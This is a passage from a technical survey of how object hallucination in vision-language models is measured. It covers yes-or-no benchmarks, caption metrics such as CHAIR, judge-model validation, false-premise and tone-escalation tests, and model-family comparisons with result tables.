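|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 4.3% | 59.1% | 96.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 6.9% | 39.8% | 90.1% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 7.5% | 49.7% | 97.8% |
| Ovis2-8B | 8.8% | 55.2% | 98.0% |
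| InternVL2.5-26B | 24.1% | 42.7% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | – | 23.0% | 95.7% |

PaliGemma2-3B has the lowest false positive rate on POPE and the highest on DASH-B. This may be partly because the original PaliGemma helped find DASH-B's images, and PaliGemma2 probably shares some of its weaknesses.

The question's wording may also matter. On the images found with the generator, the original PaliGemma answered yes 88% of the time to "Can a [object] be seen in the image?" but only 28% of the time to "Is [object] in the image?", a question used in its training. Some drop is to be expected because DASH had selected the images using wording close to the first question, but the Vicuna version of LLaVA-NeXT answered yes 87% of the time to both. A model trained on one form of question can therefore look much more reliable than it is, so a tester should try several forms.

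The rates on DASH-B are useful for comparing models on hard cases, and for showing that a low rate on POPE doesn't carry over to images outside COCO. They don't estimate how often a model hallucinates in ordinary use, because for each image without the object, at least three models had already wrongly answered "yes".

### PhD: separating the causes

A false yes can have several causes, which neither POPE nor DASH-B tells apart. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *PhD*, consider three: the model may not see enough detail, it may trust misleading text in the prompt over the picture, or it may trust its general knowledge over an unusual picture. Their benchmark has four modes:

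| Mode | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Base | an everyday photograph and a question |
| Inaccurate context | the same, after a text that suggests a wrong answer without directly contradicting the image |
| Incorrect context | the same, after a text that contradicts the image |
| Counter-common-sense | an AI-generated picture of something odd, such as a car with square wheels, and a question |

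The roughly 102,000 questions cover objects, attributes, positions, numbers and emotions. ChatGPT generates candidate wrong answers, and CLIP picks the one that best fits the picture. For a picture of a black motorcycle followed by a red bus, the question is "Is the motorcycle red?" Each such question is paired with one whose answer is yes, in this case "Is the motorcycle black?"

The main score, the PhD Index, is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on yes questions (R₁) and on no questions (R₀):

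PhD Index = 2 · R₁ · R₀ / (R₁ + R₀)

The index is zero for a model that always gives the same answer, which avoids one fault of F1. But it still averages two kinds of error. On POPE's adversarial questions, the same formula would give InternVL2.5-26B 0.84 and PaliGemma2-3B 0.87, so it too would hide most of the difference in their false positive rates.

Models with similar POPE scores can have very different PhD scores. Qwen-VL scored 0.86 on POPE and GPT-4o 0.88, but their PhD Indexes were 0.49 and 0.81. LLaVA-1.5 scored 0.84 on POPE and 0.27 on PhD. GPT-4o answered only a random sample of 2,000 questions.

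Scores for the separate modes show where models differ. On questions about objects in the base mode, Qwen-VL and the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6 had almost the same index, at 0.78 and 0.79. Inaccurate text lowered Qwen-VL's index to 0.63 and LLaVA-1.6's to 0.49. Text that contradicted the image lowered them to 0.25 and 0.18, even though the prompt included an instruction to follow the image if they conflicted. These three modes use the same photographs and questions, so the added text must account for the drop. The counter-common-sense mode uses different pictures, so a lower score there is harder to interpret.

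The ten open models answered yes to 69% of the questions on average, and GPT-4o to 46%. Liu and colleagues found that ranking the models by PhD Index and by yes ratio gave almost exactly opposite orders (correlation −0.99), and they conclude that models need to get better at answering no. The correlation supports this less strongly than its size suggests, because the yes ratio in a balanced test is the average of recall and the false positive rate. If the models have similar recall, a higher yes ratio means more false positives, whether they come from a bias towards yes or from poor visual recognition. Training data can create such a bias, but a high yes ratio alone doesn't show that a model has one.

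### Results for newer models

*GroundCount* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2026) ran PhD on five open models with up to 4 billion parameters. It reports accuracy instead of the PhD Index, so its figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones. On base questions about objects, Qwen3-VL-2B, Ovis2.5-2B, R-4B and Molmo2-4B got 88% to 90% right, and InternVL3.5-1B got 70%. Counting was harder, with scores from 64% to 75%.

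Misleading text remains a serious problem for some of these models. When the text contradicted the image, accuracy on attributes such as colour fell from 86.5% to 74.2% for Qwen3-VL-2B and from 85.2% to 15.1% for Molmo2-4B. Guessing would give 50%, so Molmo2-4B must have followed the text in most cases. A tester could not have predicted this from its base score, which was close to Qwen3-VL-2B's.

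Larger models still make mistakes when an absent object resembles a present one. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PVFH-Bench*, used 258 COCO images and had Qwen3.5-Plus name one object in each image and an absent lookalike, such as a newspaper and a magazine. They then asked whether each was in the image. These are results without written reasoning:

| Model | Recall, present object | False positive rate, lookalike |
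|---|---|---|
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 97.3% | 17.4% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 93.8% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.8% | 20.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.7% | 26.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.8% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 96.5% | 37.2% |

With 258 questions, each false positive rate has a margin of error of about five or six percentage points, so the order of the first three models may be due to chance. Letting the models reason before answering these questions had no consistent effect. It lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's rate to 17.1% but left Qwen3.5-Plus at 21.7%.

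A model that mistakes a newspaper for a magazine produces a false positive, but the error is closer to misclassifying a real object than to inventing one. Whether some lookalikes count as errors may also depend on how the object is defined, as with the teddy bear in POPE. A model can therefore have a high false-positive rate on lookalikes while rarely inventing objects.

Questions about several images are harder still. *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 models on sets of up to ten images. Its questions about whether objects are present and how many there are use a re-annotated version of COCO. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 64.4% of all questions correctly and GPT-5 63.1%. These scores aren't hallucination rates, because the test also asks about positions and attributes, and often about which image shows something. A model that correctly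 recognises a zebra but picks the wrong image, for example, gets the question wrong without inventing an object. Models did best on simple questions about whether an object appears in any of the images.

Parts of objects are a weak point even for leading commercial models. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*, edited 118 photographs to remove a part that people would expect to see, such as the engines of an airplane. They asked whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. On the unedited photographs, all ten models correctly reported the part as visible at least 93% of the time. On the edited ones, four of the models answered as follows:

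| Model | Not visible (correct) | Hard to see | Clearly visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 1.7% | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.6% | 16.9% | 25.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 48.3% | 22.0% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.1% | 39.8% | 16.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the fewest correct answers of the ten models, but it was also the least likely to call a missing part clearly visible. It ranks last or first depending on how the tester counts "hard to see", an option that a plain yes-or-no test doesn't offer. Guo and colleagues reasonably count it as wrong, since the part is missing. But a user would probably trust "hard to see" less than a firm yes, so the two answers are worth reporting separately. The test set is small, with a margin of error of about nine points for a score near 50%, and they present it as a demonstration of the problem, not a ranking.

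## Testing open-ended answers and misleading requests

Yes-or-no questions only cover objects that the tester thought to ask about. A model describing a photograph in its own words can invent anything, and it can also repeat a false claim from the user's request. Testing for either problem requires scoring free text.

### CHAIR: counting invented objects

The standard measure for descriptions is older than instruction-tuned models. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which has a version per object mention and a version per caption:

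CHAIRi = mentions of absent objects / all mentions of objects

CHAIRs = captions that mention an absent object / all captions

The scoring program works on COCO photographs and checks only for COCO's 80 classes. It turns plurals into singulars, maps synonyms to classes ("player" becomes "person") and avoids counting "hot dog" as a dog. An object counts as present if COCO's annotators outlined it or if a human-written caption for the same picture mentions it. The program needs the captions because the annotators outlined only dining tables, while people also call a coffee table a "table", and it needs the outlines because people leave many visible objects out of their captions.

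Suppose a photograph shows a woman on a chair at a table, with a laptop, a cup, a book and a clock, and a model writes: "A woman sits at a table with a laptop and a cup. A dog lies under her chair, and a candle burns on the windowsill." The dog and the candle aren't in the photograph. CHAIR counts six mentions (person, table, laptop, cup, dog and chair), of which one is wrong, so CHAIRi is 1/6, or 17%. CHAIRs counts the whole caption as hallucinated. CHAIR ignores the candle because it isn't among the 80 classes. Coverage, often called recall, is the share of the objects present that the caption names, which here is five out of seven, or 71%.

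The model could improve its score without recognising objects more accurately. "A woman sits at a table" has a perfect CHAIRi of 0%, but its coverage is only 29%. Adding "The woman looks at the laptop, and the cup stands on the table" to the original caption contributes four correct mentions and lowers CHAIRi to 10%, although the caption still includes the hallucinated dog.

Both effects occur in practice. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) describes a method that reduced hallucination but also cut the average caption from 61.1 to 29.6 words and coverage from 78% to 70%. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) found that HA-DPO, a model trained to prefer captions with fewer hallucinations, named fewer of the objects present than the original model. Adjusting HA-DPO to restore its coverage raised the share of object mentions that repeated something already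 named in the caption from 60% to 83%, and its lower CHAIRi came from these repetitions.

CHAIRs depends on length even if the model's error rate stays the same. If each mention is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, a caption with n mentions contains an error with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 5%, this probability is 10% for two mentions and 40% for ten. The captioning models of 2018 wrote short sentences, and 7.4% to 17.7% of their captions contained an invented object. *When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) reports 53% for LLaVA-1.5, which tends to write several sentences. Its CHAIRi was 13.9%, only slightly above the 5.4% to 12.9% of the older models.

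One remedy is to compare captions of equal length. *Rethinking Visual Neglect* (2026) cuts every caption after 64 tokens before scoring it. This is easy, but it discards the end of long captions, where hallucination may be worst. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reviews research showing that hallucination increases with caption length. *Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead counts invented objects per 100 tokens, which keeps the whole caption but means that padding can improve the score. It is safest to report CHAIRi, coverage and average length together, and to add a fixed-length comparison if the lengths differ much.

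### GAVIE: relevancy and accuracy

CHAIR cannot detect a wrong colour, an invented candle or an answer that ignores the request. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* (2023) proposed a broader measure, GAVIE (GPT4-Assisted Visual Instruction Evaluation). GPT-4 receives the request, the model's response and short descriptions of parts of the picture, with their positions, from the Visual Genome dataset, but not the picture itself. It gives the response two scores from 0 to 10: accuracy, for agreement with the picture's content, and relevancy, for following the request.

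If someone asks which animal is in the photograph of the ginger cat, "Cats sleep for most of the day" should get a high accuracy score and a low relevancy score. "A dog" should get the reverse. Here are the scores of five early models:

| Model | Accuracy | Relevancy |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 5.93 | 7.34 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 4.84 | 6.35 |
| LLaVA | 4.36 | 6.11 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 4.14 | 5.81 |
| Multimodal-GPT | 0.91 | 1.79 |

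The two columns rank the models identically. Better models may be better at both, but GPT-4 may also have confused the two criteria. InstructBLIP scored 7.22 for relevancy on requests that mentioned an absent object, such as a hot-air balloon, but only 2.73 on requests that gave a real object false attributes, such as the wrong clothes for a woman. There is no obvious reason why its answers should follow the second kind of request so much less well, so GPT-4 probably lowered the relevancy score partly because the answers were inaccurate. A tester can reduce this risk by scoring relevancy in a separate call that contains only the request and the response.

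Three human experts also rated the responses. All three ranked InstructBLIP first among these five models and Multimodal-GPT last, as GAVIE did, but they disagreed about LLaVA. One placed it fourth, and another rated it almost as highly as InstructBLIP. When the researchers scored each response five times with GAVIE, the standard deviation of the accuracy score was as high as 2.5 points for some models. A single GAVIE score is therefore weak evidence about an individual answer, though averages over many answers are more stable.

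The list of descriptions is another source of error, because a true detail that the list omits can look like a hallucination. Visual Genome doesn't record facial expressions, for example, so the researchers removed all requests about them.

### Checking text without a reference

A reference-free checker needs only the picture and the text. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, built one called VBackChecker, which tries to find the part of the picture that each sentence describes:

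1. The checker receives the picture and one sentence, such as a description of a tree visible between columns on the right.
2. A 7-billion-parameter vision-language model accepts or rejects the sentence.
3. If it accepts, a connected program outlines the matching region, so that a person can see what the checker found.
4. If it rejects, it writes a reason, for example that the tree is on the left.

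The checker trained on 300,000 correct descriptions and 500,000 with errors that other models had deliberately inserted. To test it, the researchers collected 3,000 descriptions from 18 models and had three people check each one for hallucinations, with the majority deciding. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Checker | Overall accuracy | Hallucinated descriptions rejected | Correct descriptions accepted |
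|---|---|---|---|
| VBackChecker | 62.5 | 64.1 | 60.9 |
| GPT-4o | 63.9 | 31.4 | 93.9 |
| GPT-4o, explaining its verdict | 68.3 | 53.8 | 81.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 47.9 | 98.8 | 0.9 |

About half of the descriptions contained a hallucination, so a program that always gave the same verdict would score about 50%. LLaVA-OneVision does almost exactly that. VBackChecker comes close to GPT-4o in overall accuracy, but neither is good enough to measure a hallucination rate directly. If h is a model's true rate, c the share of hallucinated descriptions that the checker rejects and f the share of correct ones that it wrongly rejects, the measured rate is

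c · h + f · (1 − h)

For VBackChecker, c is 0.64 and f is 0.39. A model that hallucinates in 10% of its descriptions would get a measured rate of 42%, and one that hallucinates in 30% would get 47%. The real gap of 20 points would shrink to five, or to seven with GPT-4o's explained verdicts.

The formula also assumes that the checker's error rates are the same for every model's text, but they differ. VBackChecker accepted 75.0% of Fuyu-8B's correct descriptions but only 52.5% of GPT-4o's, so comparing the two models with it would make GPT-4o look worse than it is. Such a checker is more useful for flagging sentences for a person to review than for comparing models.

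### Validating a judge model

An automated judge mostly has to recognise synonyms when it scores single labels, but in a long answer it has to find one false claim among many true ones. A tester should therefore compare its verdicts on long answers with human verdicts.

*HALP* (2026) is a good example of checking a judge model against people. Three experts independently labelled 200 answers, and their agreement was high (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance). The GPT-4 judge matched the experts' consensus in 97% of cases, with a margin of error of about two or three points. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026), which covers aerial and satellite images, compared three judge models with their majority verdict and, on 100 answers, with human labels. GPT-5.2 agreed with the majority 94.8% of the time, but its own vote counted towards that majority,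 so the comparison with human labels is the stronger check.

A judge's overall agreement with people can mislead if hallucinations are rare. If 90% of the answers are fine, a judge that never finds an error agrees with people 90% of the time. The tester should report how many hallucinations the judge caught and how many good answers it rejected, separately for each model. Comparing short and long answers also helps, because judges tend to favour long ones, as *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* notes.

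### Requests with a false premise

The question "What colour is the chair?" assumes that the image contains a chair. If it doesn't, the model has to notice this without being asked and contradict the user. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) distinguishes this task from answering POPE's direct questions.

In April 2026, Khayatan and colleagues published a benchmark, HalluScope, that puts both demands to models on the same COCO photographs. Each picture comes with four questions. For a baseball scene, they are:

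- whether there is a baseball bat, which is present;
- whether there is a statue, a random absent object;
- whether there is a baseball cap, which is absent but plausible;
- "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?"

As in POPE's adversarial version, the plausible object is one that tends to appear together with the objects in the picture. Another language model judged whether each answer to the last question rejected the false premise. These are the percentages of correct answers on the version that uses COCO's own object labels:

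| Model | Present | Random absent | Plausible absent | False premise rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0 | 97.2 | 81.5 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5 | 97.9 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6 | 94.1 | 64.9 | 41.6 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5 | 85.6 | 61.2 | 29.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 6.3 |

Khayatan and colleagues conclude that most hallucinations come from text and learned associations, because the models did so well on the first two questions. This doesn't fully follow, since the third column also tests finer vision. A statue is easy to rule out at a baseball game, but a baseball cap may be hard to tell from a helmet. Programs and a vision-language model checked that the plausible objects were absent, and they can also make mistakes.

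The difference between the last two columns is better evidence, because both questions concern the same object in the same picture. When asked directly, InternVL3.5-8B said the plausible object was absent in 64.9% of cases, but it rejected the misleading question's premise in only 41.6%. So for at least 23% of the pictures, it answered the direct question correctly but accepted the false premise. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the figure is at least 48%.

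### Four waterlilies where there are three

*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (January 2026) studied the same problem using wrong object counts. It tested LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro, each with about 7 billion parameters, on photographs from CountBench. The researchers first asked each model to count the objects and kept only the pictures it counted correctly. Then they asked the model to describe one to five objects too many, for example "Describe the four waterlilies" when there were three. A program extracted the first number in the answer, ignoring numbers in phrases such as "there are not eight".

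When a picture showed two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number, but they repeated the request's false number in about 20% to 40% of cases, mostly when it was only one too high. With more than four objects, they repeated the false number in up to 80% to 90% of cases, and the size of the exaggeration made little difference. One model described 59 cats in a picture of nine. When asked about 52 glasses in a picture of two, Qwen2-VL described them as arranged in 13 rows of four.

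The researchers then looked for the components responsible. An attention head is a small unit that brings information from other tokens into the processing of the current one, and each layer of a language model has many of them. To disable a head, the researchers replaced its output at every token with its average over all T tokens:

h̄ = (1/T) · Σ hₜ

This removes the information about individual tokens but preserves the typical strength of the signal. They disabled one head at a time, ranked the heads by how many false numbers turned into true ones, and finally disabled the best three together in Qwen2-VL and the best ten in the other two models. The table gives percentages of answers before and after:

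| Model | False number repeated | True number given |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.6 → 1.4 | 45.7 → 77.8 |
| Qwen2-VL | 56.5 → 3.2 | 37.7 → 70.7 |
| Janus-Pro | 64.1 → 10.2 | 30.5 → 70.9 |

The reduction of "at least 40%" in the paper's summary is in percentage points. As a share of the original errors, the reduction is at least 84%. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers lowered the error rate by only two to six points.

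The researchers had picked the heads for their effect on counting, so a different task is a stricter check. They asked the models to describe objects but named the wrong colour, such as a purple banana when the one in the image was yellow. Disabling the same heads reduced how often the models accepted the false colour from 99.0% to 4.8% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 79.7% to 20.3% in Qwen2-VL and from 85.2% to 44.6% in Janus-Pro. Accuracy on POPE stayed the same or rose by one point. But disabling ten heads instead of three in Qwen2-VL nearly eliminated the benefit, probably because it disrupted the model's text generation in general.

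The heads work differently in the three models. In LLaVA-OneVision, disabling them suppressed every kind of copying. The share of attention going to the picture rose by 12 percentage points in one early layer, and accuracy on plain counting questions rose from 76.9% to 81.2%. The heads may therefore also have interfered with the model's use of the picture when the request contained nothing false.

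In Janus-Pro, they mainly seem to copy the form of the request. The share of answers that used a digit, as the prompt did, fell from 44% to 3%, while correct answers nearly always spelled the number out. Attention to the picture rose by less than four points, and plain counting didn't improve.

Before the heads were disabled, Qwen2-VL often wrote its own sentence with the false colour ("The banana is purple"). Afterwards, it more often kept the request's wording and corrected the colour, as in "The yellow banana". The pattern is less clear for numbers, because the model's use of digits fell from 28% to 5%. The researchers don't know whether design, training data or the choice of heads explains these differences.

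### More forceful wording

Two related studies tested whether models invent more when the request becomes more insistent. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Tone Matters*, generated 600 images for a benchmark called Ghost-100, in which the requested information is missing or unreadable. A badge may have a blurred name, for instance, or a clock no hands. Each picture comes with five requests:

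1. Is the name clearly visible? Answer yes or no.
2. Please attempt to transcribe it.
3. Transcribe it accurately.
4. You are required to transcribe it.
5. Provide it immediately, "without refusal, explanation, or deviation".

Human annotators judged whether each answer contained invented content. The share of answers that did rose sharply from level 1 to level 2 in all three models, but it fell at level 3 in Qwen3-VL-8B, at level 4 in Qwen2-VL-7B and at level 5 in MiniCPM-V 2.6.

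Hong and colleagues suggest that aggressive wording triggers refusals learned in safety training, which is plausible, but they did not test it. In one example, the model gave an invented name at levels 3 and 4, then withheld the name for privacy reasons at level 5. That refusal counts as a success, even though the model had not reported that the name was illegible.

The successor by Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, has 800 images and nine models. It adds scenes that suggest an object without containing it, such as a speaker at a podium with no microphone. Fixed rules decide whether an answer invents something, and GPT-4o-mini rates its severity from 1 (refusal) to 5 (elaborate invention) without seeing the picture. These are averages over all five levels:

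| Model | Answers with invention | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 2.1% | 1.23 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 14.4% | 1.13 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.0% | 2.27 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.2% | 2.52 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 34.0% | 2.62 |
| InternVL3-8B | 35.4% | 2.71 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 41.1% | 2.91 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 47.8% | 2.94 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 52.2% | 3.08 |

Some of these figures need caution because the paper's text gives different averages for InternVL2.5 (3.4%) and DeepSeek-VL (61.8%), and the results by level imply an average of at least 3.0% for Gemma-4. The two measures also disagree. A severity of 3 or more is supposed to mean that the model invented something, but with an average severity of 1.13, at most 6.5% of InternVL2.5's answers could have scored that high, less than half the share the rules found.

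As the wording went from mildest (level 1) to harshest (level 5), the rate rose from 23.1% to 41.8% in Qwen2.5-VL, from 21.4% to 37.6% in Qwen3-VL and from 38.6% to 63.8% in DeepSeek-VL. InternVL2.5's rate stayed between 14.1% and 14.6% throughout. Gemma-4's rate rose from 1.5% to 13.5% at level 3, then fell to 0.1% at level 5, so a test using only the mildest and harshest wording would have missed this increase.

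Tone isn't quite the only thing that changes between levels, although Jiang and colleagues present it that way. For names and times, level 1 is a yes-or-no question and the others ask for a transcription, so the first jump may reflect the new task. For absent objects, levels 4 and 5 tell the model to answer "present" when it is unsure. A model that follows this instruction has not necessarily hallucinated the object.

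An automatic check passed 717 of the 800 pictures (90%), but only 78% of those in which a person's pose or action implies an object. The main results include all 800, so some answers counted as inventions may correctly describe the picture.

### Too obedient, or unable to see?

A model may accept a false premise because it fails to detect the error from the image, or because it gives the request more weight than the image. The counting experiment is evidence against the first explanation, since it used only pictures that the model had counted correctly. But a model can count correctly with low confidence. As the number of objects grew, the models assigned less probability to the true number and more to its neighbours. In Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro, the pictures with less certain counts were also the ones where the false number tended to override the true one (correlations of 0.37 and 0.46), although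 the link was very weak in LLaVA-OneVision (0.10). Weak perception of the image therefore seems to make a model more likely to accept a false premise.

The models' written reasoning on PVFH-Bench, Wang and colleagues' test with absent lookalikes, shows how this can happen. One model described an object as "a newspaper or a large magazine". Without further hedging, it then treated the object as the one in the question and worked out its position.

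Retraining gives stronger evidence that the models often have the visual information they need. Khayatan and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL on 20,000 pairs of better and worse answers, adjusting only the language model. LLaVA-1.5 then rejected 85% of HalluScope's false premises, up from 6%, but it also became more likely to reject true ones. On another benchmark, CP-Bench, its accuracy rose from 0.5% to 73.5% on false premises and fell from 100% to 72.4% on true ones. The average of the two rose from 50%, the score for accepting every premise, to 73%. The model therefore got better at telling true premises from false ones, even though its vision encoder hadn't changed.

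It is much less certain whether instruction tuning causes this behaviour, because none of these studies compares a model before and after tuning. Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision have different vision encoders but build on the same language model, Qwen2, and they share five of their ten most influential copying heads, including the top two. This suggests that the mechanism comes from the language model and may have existed before it was trained on images.

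Long before instruction tuning, text could lead captioning models to mention objects that weren't in the picture. Rohrbach and colleagues compared these invented objects with the predictions of two programs, one given only the picture and the other only the preceding words. Models that hallucinated more made errors that were more consistent with the preceding words. In the caption "a plate of food with broccoli and a fork", "fork" was a likely next word, but the picture contained no fork. This error reflects reliance on familiar word patterns rather than a misleading request, since no user had asked about a fork.

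Training data can make a model more likely to accept false premises. *Describe, Don't Ask* (2026) compared several ways of training Qwen3.5-9B further. The versions trained on questions about objects that were always in the picture accepted false premises, such as a mention of a bicycle when the picture showed a scooter. The version trained to describe pictures rejected them. The evidence consists of selected examples, so it shows that the effect can occur but not how often.

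### Adding misleading requests to a test

A tester can build such items from ordinary photographs:

1. **Choose something absent but plausible.** One way is to edit an expected object out of the picture. People should check that it is really gone.
2. **Ask about it directly first.** "Is there a chair?" or "How many waterlilies are there?" shows whether the model can recognise the facts. Each question should go into a new conversation, so that the first answer can't influence the next.
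3. **Make the misleading request.** "What colour is the chair?" should come with a matching question about an object that is present, because a model that disputes everything would otherwise get a perfect score.
4. **Vary the force separately.** All versions should ask for the same thing and leave room for an honest answer. An instruction to guess when unsure belongs in a separate test.
5. **Sort the answers.** A correction of the false premise, an invention, an unexplained refusal and an irrelevant reply are different outcomes. People should check a sample of the judge's verdicts for every model.

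The most informative figure is the share of false premises that the model accepts among the pictures where it answered the direct question correctly. This distinguishes going along with a misleading request from failing to recognise what is in the picture better than the overall rate does, although some correct "no" answers may be lucky guesses. It should be reported with the share of true premises that the model wrongly rejects.

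With 200 pictures, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about seven points, so detecting small differences between models requires a larger set. For an assistant that holds longer conversations, the test can also introduce the false premise in a later turn, as in *FPCO-Dialog* (2026).

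## Comparing model families

Published comparisons since 2023 show that some model families hallucinate much more than others, but the ranking changes with the images, the form of the question and the definition of hallucination.

### Early models against their own encoders (2023)

Zhai and colleagues used their EMT test to score each model and, separately, a vision encoder of the type the model contains. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent, with the difference from the encoder's accuracy in brackets.

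| Model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | miniImagenet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 57.0 (−20.4) | 56.7 (−38.7) | 34.5 (−41.5) | 14.1 (−64.8) |
| LLaVA-13B | 53.8 (−23.5) | 67.7 (−27.7) | 44.8 (−31.3) | 30.1 (−48.8) |
| Otter | 49.6 (−27.8) | 78.1 (−17.3) | 57.6 (−18.4) | 14.9 (−64.0) |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 45.1 (−18.6) | 95.0 (+5.2) | 17.0 (−61.9) | 12.8 (−71.1) |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 37.5 (−26.2) | 88.7 (−1.0) | 17.7 (−61.2) | 14.8 (−69.0) |
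| LENS | 22.8 (−50.9) | 13.0 (−75.2) | 0.03 (−85.1) | 7.1 (−78.8) |

A different model has the highest accuracy on each dataset. On MNIST, the top model also depends on the measure, since LLaVA-7B has the highest accuracy but InstructBLIP-7B comes closest to its encoder's accuracy.

InstructBLIP-7B beats its vision encoder by 5.2 points on CIFAR-10 but trails it by 61.9 points on CIFAR-100. Both datasets consist of tiny photographs, and the encoder classifies 78.9% of CIFAR-100 correctly, so weak vision can't explain the gap. InstructBLIP tends to write captions, which probably explains some of it. A caption of a dog will nearly always contain the CIFAR-10 label "dog", but captions are less likely to contain CIFAR-100's more specific labels.

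LENS scores far below its encoder on every dataset. Its 0.03% on CIFAR-100 is well below the 1% expected from picking listed labels at random, so most of its answers can't have been ordinary guesses from the list. But LENS's results are weak evidence about instruction tuning, because its developers never tuned it on images. The other three families have no consistent ranking across datasets.

The choice of matching rule also makes the comparison uncertain. On miniImagenet, LLaVA-7B, Otter and both sizes of InstructBLIP score between 12.8% and 14.9% with GPT-3.5 as the judge. Matching by text embeddings doubled LLaVA-7B's score, but Zhai and colleagues published embedding-based scores only for LLaVA, so these results don't show how the four models would rank under that rule.

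### Answers outside the list (2026)

Kisel and colleagues found very different rates of out-of-list answers on ImageNet in four newer models. Their corrected labels make it possible to separate the pictures by whether the list contained a right answer. These are the rates in percent:

| Model | All pictures | One object, original label right | One object, original label wrong | No right label on the list |
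|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o | 5.3 | 3.4 | 8.7 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 10.5 | 8.7 | 13.8 | 24.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 26.8 | 23.6 | 28.1 | 42.5 |

Every model gave answers outside the label list most often for pictures with no correct label on the list, where an outside answer may be the most accurate one. But these pictures are only 4.3% of the total. Without them, the overall rates of outside answers are 0.8%, 4.8%, 9.9% and 26.1%, so missing labels don't explain the differences between the models.

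The number of pictures per request explains more. Kisel and colleagues sent ten at a time to Qwen3-VL and GPT-4o, but one at a time to InternVL3.5 and LLaVA-OneVision. In the trial on 625 pictures, Qwen3-VL gave 28 out-of-list answers and GPT-4o gave 23 when the pictures were sent singly. Sending ten at a time more than doubled Qwen3-VL's count but left GPT-4o's unchanged. Batching therefore seems to account for most of Qwen3-VL's rate on the full set, which was twice GPT-4o's. It can't explain LLaVA-OneVision's high rate, because that model received single pictures.

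The out-of-list rate also depends on which pictures share a request. When all ten pictures belonged to the same class, the rate fell from 11.7% to 7.5% for Qwen3-VL and from 5.2% to 2.5% for GPT-4o.

GPT-4o also had the advantage of an enforced output format, which Kisel and colleagues set through OpenAI's programming interface. The prompts for the other models only described the format. Enforcement may have prevented GPT-4o from adding stray words around a class name, which the strict matching rule would have counted as an out-of-list answer. It did not restrict GPT-4o to the listed names, since the model still gave 1,647 answers outside the list. InternVL3.5 had the lowest rate of out-of-list answers without enforcement.

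Each family is represented by one model: InternVL3.5 with 38 billion parameters, LLaVA-OneVision with 72 billion and Qwen3-VL with 235 billion. InternVL3.5, the smallest, answered outside the list least often, so size alone can't explain the order. However, one model is weak evidence about a whole family.

### How far behind GPT-4o?

The same study shows how much the gap between families depends on the test. The table shows how far each model trails GPT-4o, in percentage points. The multiple-choice results come from 625 pictures and the others from 31,250.

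| Test | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four options, random distractors | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Four options, confusable distractors | 4.9 | 6.9 | 10.7 |
| Closed list, strict matching | 11.5 | 11.3 | 32.0 |
| Closed list, stray answers matched to nearest name | 9.7 | 12.1 | 23.7 |
| Open answers | 2.2 | 11.7 | 8.9 |
| Open answers, corrected labels | 0.9 | 9.4 | 7.0 |

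LLaVA-OneVision trails GPT-4o by 32.0 points with a strict closed list and by 8.9 points with open answers. The gap narrows because, without the list, LLaVA-OneVision scores 18.6 points higher and GPT-4o scores 4.5 points lower. Most of the 32-point gap therefore reflects LLaVA-OneVision's trouble with a long list of names. InternVL3.5's gap varies by less than one point across the three full-scale tests that use the original labels, so the form of the question is less likely to explain it.

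The small gap for Qwen3-VL depends partly on the text encoder that matches open answers to class names. Qwen3-VL trails GPT-4o by 1.6 points when Qwen3-Embedding-8B matches every model's answers and by 5.1 points when SigLIP 2 does. LLaVA-OneVision's gap hardly changes (8.3 and 8.9 points).

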